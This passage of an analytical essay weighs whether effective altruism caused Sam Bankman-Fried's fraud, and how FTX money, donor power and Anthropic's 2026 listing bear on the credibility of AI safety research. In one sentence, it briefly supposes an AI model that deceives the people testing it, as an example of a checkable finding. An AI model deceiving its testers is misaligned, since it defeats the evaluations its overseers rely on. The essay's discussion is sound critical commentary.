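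Bankman-Fried gave away little compared with what customers lost. Beck (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* that the Future Fund gave $160 million to causes aligned with effective altruism in 2022. That is about 2% of the $8 billion customers lost, which would be odd if he stole the money for charity. Dorf could reply that Bankman-Fried meant to build the fortune first and give later, and MacAskill remembers him saying in 2021 that most of the giving was some years away.

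### Hubris, an immature movement or the ideas

MacAskill blames the fraud on hubris. In his account, Bankman-Fried took one gamble after another, kept winning, and stopped listening to anyone who disagreed. MacAskill had feared that the trial would turn up a spreadsheet weighing the fraud's costs and benefits, but he came to believe that Bankman-Fried had made no such calculation.

MacAskill relies on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes finds that executives who commit fraud rarely make a deliberate calculation. They do something borderline, nobody stops them, and they see the victims only as numbers on a screen. This fits FTX, where customers' money ended up in Alameda's account and where, MacAskill had heard, there was no board.

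It is also a convenient explanation for a man who co-founded the movement and advised the Future Fund. One of his arguments is weak. He says the fraud was so harmful by any utilitarian's count that a calculation could hardly have recommended it, but overconfident people calculate badly, and even someone who followed the double-or-nothing sums faithfully would almost always be ruined.

MacAskill concedes that the ideas could have influenced Bankman-Fried less directly. Perhaps he felt that his good deeds entitled him to some bad ones, an effect psychologists call moral licensing, though MacAskill is unsure how well the experiments hold up. Or he may have picked up a general habit of ignoring what could go wrong. If he got that habit from people who told him to maximise expected value, then effective altruism contributed to the fraud even if nobody reasoned that its ideas justified fraud. This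 seems to be the most believable version of the causal claim, but it is also the hardest to test.

The early history of Alameda counts against any stronger claim. A group of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, some of them effective altruists, told him that the firm would collapse under him and that either he or they must go. They thought he was reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. They left, so some people who shared many of his ideals had considered the same risks and rejected them.

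The episode looks worse for the movement's leaders, who had heard about the dispute and later embraced Bankman-Fried anyway. In his Vox article *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Dylan Matthews (2022) blames a culture that was "deeply immature and myopic" and lacked the practices of older philanthropic institutions, rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. Leading venture capital firms also missed the fraud, and one of the colleagues who had walked out later kept most of his savings on FTX. Better practices in the movement might therefore not have exposed the fraud, though they might have kept Bankman-Fried from becoming the movement's public face.

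*The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, an essay in Wired, ties the carelessness to earning to give itself. It argues that someone who must maximise wealth at every moment will never spend money on "boring grown-up things" like auditors and a finance chief. But skipping them is a poor way to maximise wealth, because an auditor costs a multibillion-dollar exchange very little and a collapse would wipe it out. A donor who wanted to give as much as possible would hire one from the start.

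Morris puts most of the blame on effective altruism's ideas. In *Stealing the Future* (2025), which grew out of his draft chapters, he argues that the movement led Bankman-Fried to believe that ends justify means. Beck, who reviewed the book for the legal site Lawfare, thinks effective altruism may have shaped Bankman-Fried's outlook but that Morris fails to show it was the main influence. Bankman-Fried's taste for gambling, which Morris also describes, might explain as much.

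Beck thinks the best evidence in the book is Bankman-Fried's speech at his sentencing, when he insisted for about twenty minutes that FTX would have survived and showed little of the remorse that might have helped him. The speech does suggest that he believed his claim that the customers' money was never really lost, but someone who believes that doesn't need a theory to justify stealing it. Beck also sees Bankman-Fried's recent campaign for a pardon, including posts from prison about becoming a Republican, as a sign that he readily adapts his beliefs to his needs.

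### Marx and Silverman on the trial

Marx returned to the case twice in 2023, both times with Jacob Silverman, a journalist and co-author of *Easy Money*, a book on crypto fraud. They recorded the Tech Won't Save Us episode *Sam Bankman-Fried On Trial* as the trial opened in October, and discussed the evidence and the chances of a conviction. The episode's notes do not mention effective altruism. They link to an interview in which Bankman-Fried, in the notes' words, "basically admitted" that yield farming, a way of earning returns on crypto deposits, was a Ponzi scheme.

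The second conversation, *Sam Bankman-Fried is Guilty w/ Jacob Silverman*, came out on 9 November 2023, a week after the verdict. According to its description, the episode discusses how Bankman-Fried's "negative traits are common across Silicon Valley", but the description doesn't attribute this view to either speaker. The view fits Silverman's earlier writing. In *The Many Confessions of Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in The Nation in December 2022, he placed Bankman-Fried on a "grim roster of conference-hopping elites" alongside Mark Zuckerberg and Benjamin Netanyahu. The view also fits Marx, who usually criticises the technology industry as a whole.

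If those traits are common among founders, most of whom have never tried to earn to give, effective altruism looks much less like the special cause of the fraud. The notes link to a report on Elizabeth Holmes, who is serving eleven years for deceiving investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, and Beck uses the same comparison. Holmes was not an effective altruist, but she too thought her company would do so much good that she could fake its results until the technology worked. Even Morris, in his newsletter, writes that FTX was "not simply an aberration" and implicates much that society considers normal.

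Some critics on the left go further and say that nobody can make a billion dollars without doing harm. The New Republic made this argument in response to MacAskill's defence of the movement. If so, Bankman-Fried would have done harm in making his fortune even if he had never taken his customers' deposits. But the argument applies to every billionaire, so it cannot explain why he stole from his customers when most do not.

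Common faults such as arrogance can't explain the fraud, since most arrogant founders never take their customers' money. Bankman-Fried also had an exchange that held other people's money, a trading firm with secret access to it, and nobody in a position to refuse him. Earning to give helped put him in finance, but a less idealistic trader with the same access and losses could have done the same thing.

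## What the scandal shows about effective altruist influence on AI safety

Bankman-Fried's fortune also helped fund AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some critics trust the field less because some of its money came from a fraudster. Whether that distrust is justified depends partly on how much he gave and what the money funded.

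### FTX's money in AI

By mid-June 2022, less than four months after its launch, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Area | Grants and investments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism itself | 61 | $34 million |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Everything else | 95 | About $48 million |

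AI projects received the most grants but not the most money, because many of their grants were small. The fund had given more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and they picked 60 of the 76 AI projects. Staff checked their choices for conflicts of interest and possible harm, typically within 72 hours. One regrant, of $490,000, was for a nine-week summer programme for up to 100 students on machine learning and its safety. Another put $35,000 towards a retreat on AI policy. Häggström, whose doomsday example Torres used against longtermism, also received a grant.

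The collapse stopped some of the payments. Groups that had already been paid could not be sure of keeping the money, because a bankruptcy estate can sue to recover what an insolvent company gave away.

In 2021 Bankman-Fried's companies FTX and Alameda paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had close ties to effective altruism. That was 25 times what the Future Fund had awarded to AI projects by June 2022, and most of the $500 million was customers' money. In February 2024, Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* estimated that the stake could fetch well over $2 billion, but the FTX estate sold it for about $1.3 billion. The estate arranged to sell most of the shares in March, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, and sold the last 15 million about two months later for $452 million, as Bitcoinist reported.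 The total was 2.7 times the purchase price, but it went towards repaying creditors and did not fund AI safety research.

### Marx on artificial general intelligence

In the New Statesman essay, Marx complains that MacAskill treats as inevitable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds all human intellectual abilities. Marx says its arrival is "not at all clear to critical experts in the field". Marx also dislikes the claims MacAskill bases on this assumption. MacAskill writes that if every human died, AI agents might continue civilisation for billions of years. He also thinks that AGI could take on the values of the time when people build it and make them very hard to change, so longtermists should try to influence those values soon. Marx doubts this, and asks what values MacAskill would want to preserve.

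That is a good question for anyone who hopes to shape the values of the far future. Marx's doubt that AGI is inevitable is a weaker objection. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of AGI this century already has reason to prepare for it, so Marx would have to show that the chance is tiny. That has become much harder since 2022. By late 2026 AI systems were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. This progress makes AGI reasonable to plan for, even though it doesn't prove that AGI is inevitable.

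Marx returned to the subject in late 2023, after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen argues that technology, left to free markets, will bring abundance, and that people who slow AI down will cost lives. Marx replied in their newsletter, Disconnect, that Silicon Valley's talk of "god-like AI" often feels more like religion than business, and noted how many of Andreessen's sentences begin "We believe". They also quoted David Noble, who argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the hope of salvation through machines diverts attention from more urgent concerns. For Marx, these include Amazon's and Uber's use of technology against their workers, and Israel's use of AI to find more targets in Gaza.

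The article mentions neither effective altruism nor FTX. Andreessen opposes the effective altruists who want to restrain AI, yet Marx makes a similar objection to him and to MacAskill, that they use a promised future to excuse the power of billionaires today. If the objection applies both to people who want to speed AI up and to people who want to slow it down, it can't show that something is wrong with AI safety in particular.

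Marx came closer to a specific charge in the December 2023 episode of Tech Won't Save Us with Torres. They complained that Britain's Conservative government had pushed for AI regulation that suited the "doomers", people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and that focused on "far future stuff rather than the reality". Weeks later the deputy prime minister announced an AI "hit squad" to reduce the number of public-sector workers. Marx worries that a government can look responsible about AI by regulating distant dangers while using it in ways that hurt people now. The example shows that a government can do both at once, but not that the fear of extinction made the job cuts any easier. A government that wanted a smaller civil service had its own reasons to try.

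### Who connected FTX to AI safety

Marx does not connect FTX to AI safety in the essay, the Andreessen article or the December episode. In the episode they mention Bankman-Fried once, recalling that longtermism was "in the air" when the podcast was covering him and crypto. Many longtermists work on AI, so readers can easily make the connection themselves.

Other writers connected them openly, especially after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Two of the board's three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted this and said the movement's reputation had "cratered" along with Bankman-Fried's fortunes. In Fortune, Roberts (2023) called it "a safe bet" that the affair would make effective altruism even less popular. Altman soon returned, and Toner and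 McCauley lost their seats. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that some effective altruists now feared the affair would hurt their reputation as much as FTX had. Days before the firing, OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed how to end the company's associations with the movement.

The scandal had therefore probably damaged effective altruists' standing in the AI industry somewhat, though that doesn't settle whether they were right about AI. Marx's Tech Won't Save Us episode on Altman's removal, with the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac, seems to have had a different emphasis. The episode notes mention OpenAI's future and how Microsoft benefits from the companies' partnership, but not effective altruism.

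### Donors and the risks that researchers study

In the GISME article, the philosophers Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein make a more serious argument than guilt by association. They say philanthropy has a simple power structure, in which rich donors can stop giving to any organisation that strays too far from their wishes. Effective altruism was supposed to limit this power by discouraging wasteful spending. Táíwò and Stein think it has instead given donors new tools, including longtermism as a justification for their pet projects.

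Táíwò and Stein's main example is Open Philanthropy, the movement's dominant grant-maker. In 2021 it gave $80 million to the study of risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, although malaria had killed 627,000 people the year before. The comparison is a little unfair, since it compares a whole field of research with a single charity and leaves out any other giving by Open Philanthropy to global health. But Táíwò and Stein are surely right that donors affect how many people study a problem. The Future Fund's summer programme cost about $4,900 per student, so a donor could introduce a hundred young people to AI safety before they had chosen a career for about $490,000.

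The same figures make it hard to blame Bankman-Fried for the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy spent its $80 million the year before the Future Fund opened, four times what the fund had awarded to AI by June 2022. The ideas were older still, since Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, a website where people discussed the risks of AI, around 2009, when Bankman-Fried was a teenager. Bankman-Fried came to effective altruism caring mainly about animals and later took up its longtermist causes, so the movement's thinkers seem to have influenced him at least as much as he influenced them.

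Táíwò and Stein could accept all this. A movement produces many ideas, and rich people fund work on the ones they like. Over time, its priorities can move towards its donors' tastes without anyone giving an order. Táíwò and Stein cite no case in which a donor pressed a researcher to change a finding, but this version of their argument doesn't require one.

It is less clear that Bankman-Fried had an interest in what the research found. His Anthropic shares would gain value if investors came to believe that very powerful AI was near, but lose value if governments took the warnings seriously enough to stop companies from building it. White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that talk of all-powerful AI, whether it kills everyone or cures every disease, distracts from biased algorithms, hidden low-paid labour and the erosion of artists' rights, and that this distraction is "incredibly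 convenient" for those who stand to profit. This could be true of a company that sells AI while warning about more advanced systems in the distant future, but it fits Yudkowsky badly because he wants to pause AI research indefinitely, which would ruin the companies that supposedly benefit from his warnings.

Suppose, though, that donors do favour one answer. In an invented example, 100 people are qualified to study whether AI could cause human extinction, and 20 of them think the danger is serious while 80 don't. A donor worried about AI pays all 20 of the first group to write a paper each, but only 10 of the second. Two thirds of the papers will come from people who think the danger is serious, although four fifths of the qualified people disagree. Even if every author is honest and every paper competent, anyone who counts papers to find out what most experts think will get the wrong answer.

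So readers should give less weight to the size of the field, or to agreement among people paid by the same donors, but they have much less reason to discount a result that others can check. If a researcher shows that an AI model deceives the people testing it, a sceptic with different funding can repeat the test.

All of this would hold even if the donor were honest. A funder's crime also doesn't make a claim false. The Future Fund awarded more to work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe than to AI, and FTX's collapse doesn't show that pandemics are harmless.

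Defenders of the field can add that many people who warn about AI have nothing to do with effective altruism. White concedes in a footnote that the "vast majority" of those who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists. But the researchers she names, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, work mainly on the harm AI does now and are among the sharpest critics of talk about extinction, so her concession gives the field only limited help. A better example is Geoffrey Hinton, whose career began decades before effective altruism existed. He shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has warned since 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity.

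### The TESCREAL label

Torres's case against AI safety is mostly about where its ideas came from. With Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and beliefs that are popular in Silicon Valley:

- transhumanism, the wish to enhance human beings with technology;
- extropianism, an optimistic and strongly libertarian early form of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will soon transform the world;
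- cosmism, which adds the settlement and re-engineering of space;
- rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

In the December 2023 episode, Torres told Marx that AI safety "came directly out of the TESCREAL movement". Torres also discussed effective accelerationism, whose supporters want to build AI as fast as possible. Torres said that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, accelerationists and longtermists would be an inch apart, and AI ethicists such as Bender and Gebru would be about three feet away. Accelerationists and longtermists disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone, but both want to merge with machines and colonise space.

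In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan agrees that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI policy, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely decide how it goes. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies.

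Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it, and people who don't will worry more about something else, such as climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. This is nearly right. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is

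0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million,

or about 128 years of malaria deaths at the 2020 rate. Someone who cared nothing for future generations would still have reason to want that risk reduced. Philosophy matters more when the chance is one in a billion and the case rests on future people. But Brennan says that people who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI well before 2100, and that hardly any of them would devote their lives to a chance so small.

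According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So even the best-known critic of AI safety wants stricter limits on AI than many people who work in the field.

On Bankman-Fried himself, Brennan says only that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. That is a fair answer to the charge that the movement approves of fraud, but it doesn't address Táíwò and Stein's argument that a movement can depend too much on its donors, even honest ones.

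### Anthropic's new fortunes

The argument about donors became more pressing in 2026. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, valued at around $1.5 trillion, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Two months before the listing, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had predicted that it would send "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism, and called Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

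Torres's first reason for alarm is that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried. Torres also recalls that Effective Ventures, the umbrella body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought a manor near Oxford for $18.5 million to host conferences. The purchase shows that effective altruists can spend money badly, or at least in ways that look terrible. Bankman-Fried is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because he stole his customers' deposits, while Anthropic's founders grew rich from shares in a company that sells a product.

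The comparison spread anyway, partly because Netflix happened to release *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison, on the day of the listing. Scharpf (2026) discusses the two events together in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. Scharpf, an economist who has built social enterprises, argues that promises to give away billions don't excuse "reckless greed today". She notes that Anthropic spent more than 90 pages of its listing documents warning investors of dangers that included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It is awkward for a company to sell shares in something it says might destroy the buyers, but that isn't evidence about whether its founders' gifts will do any good. Scharpf also complains that development economists were measuring the cost-effectiveness of aid before effective altruists were, which is fair but has no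 bearing on AI.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, examines the funding more closely. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million in grants. Nearly $490 million, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, while global health and development got about $150 million. Davis says much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for the movement's own members. Davis also cites the fundraising body Manifund's recent hiring of Ellison, despite an uproar, as a sign that the movement takes care of its members.

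The Future Fund's accounts support Davis's argument more than he may realise, because by June 2022 the largest share of its money had gone to effective altruism itself. Still, specialists in any small field tend to fund one another, because few other people know the work. This becomes a problem when nobody outside the group checks whether the money achieves anything.

Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, which favour problems that are important, neglected and tractable (possible to make progress on). He says nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and that with Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, the problem isn't short of money. The second point confuses investment in an AI company with spending on safety. Investors buy Anthropic's shares mostly because they expect it to sell a lot of AI, and a boom in sales could make safety research more neglected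 relative to the systems it has to keep up with. His first point is better, though useful work may be possible without a complete plan. He adds that several kinds of safety research have also made AI models more capable, a worry many effective altruists share.

Anthropic's shareholders have a much clearer conflict of interest than Bankman-Fried had. His stake in the company was about 8%, and he had many other ways to make money. Anthropic's founders may soon fund organisations that test its models or advise governments on how to regulate it, while most of their wealth depends on its success. If they donate shares and the organisations keep them, those organisations' budgets will also rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

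Táíwò and Stein mention "participatory funding" as a remedy, in which the people affected by a charity's work share control of its money. AI could affect almost everyone, so it is hard to see who would sit on the funding committee. A simpler rule would bar anyone who evaluates Anthropic from taking money from people who own its shares. Groups that followed this rule would probably have far less money than groups that did not.
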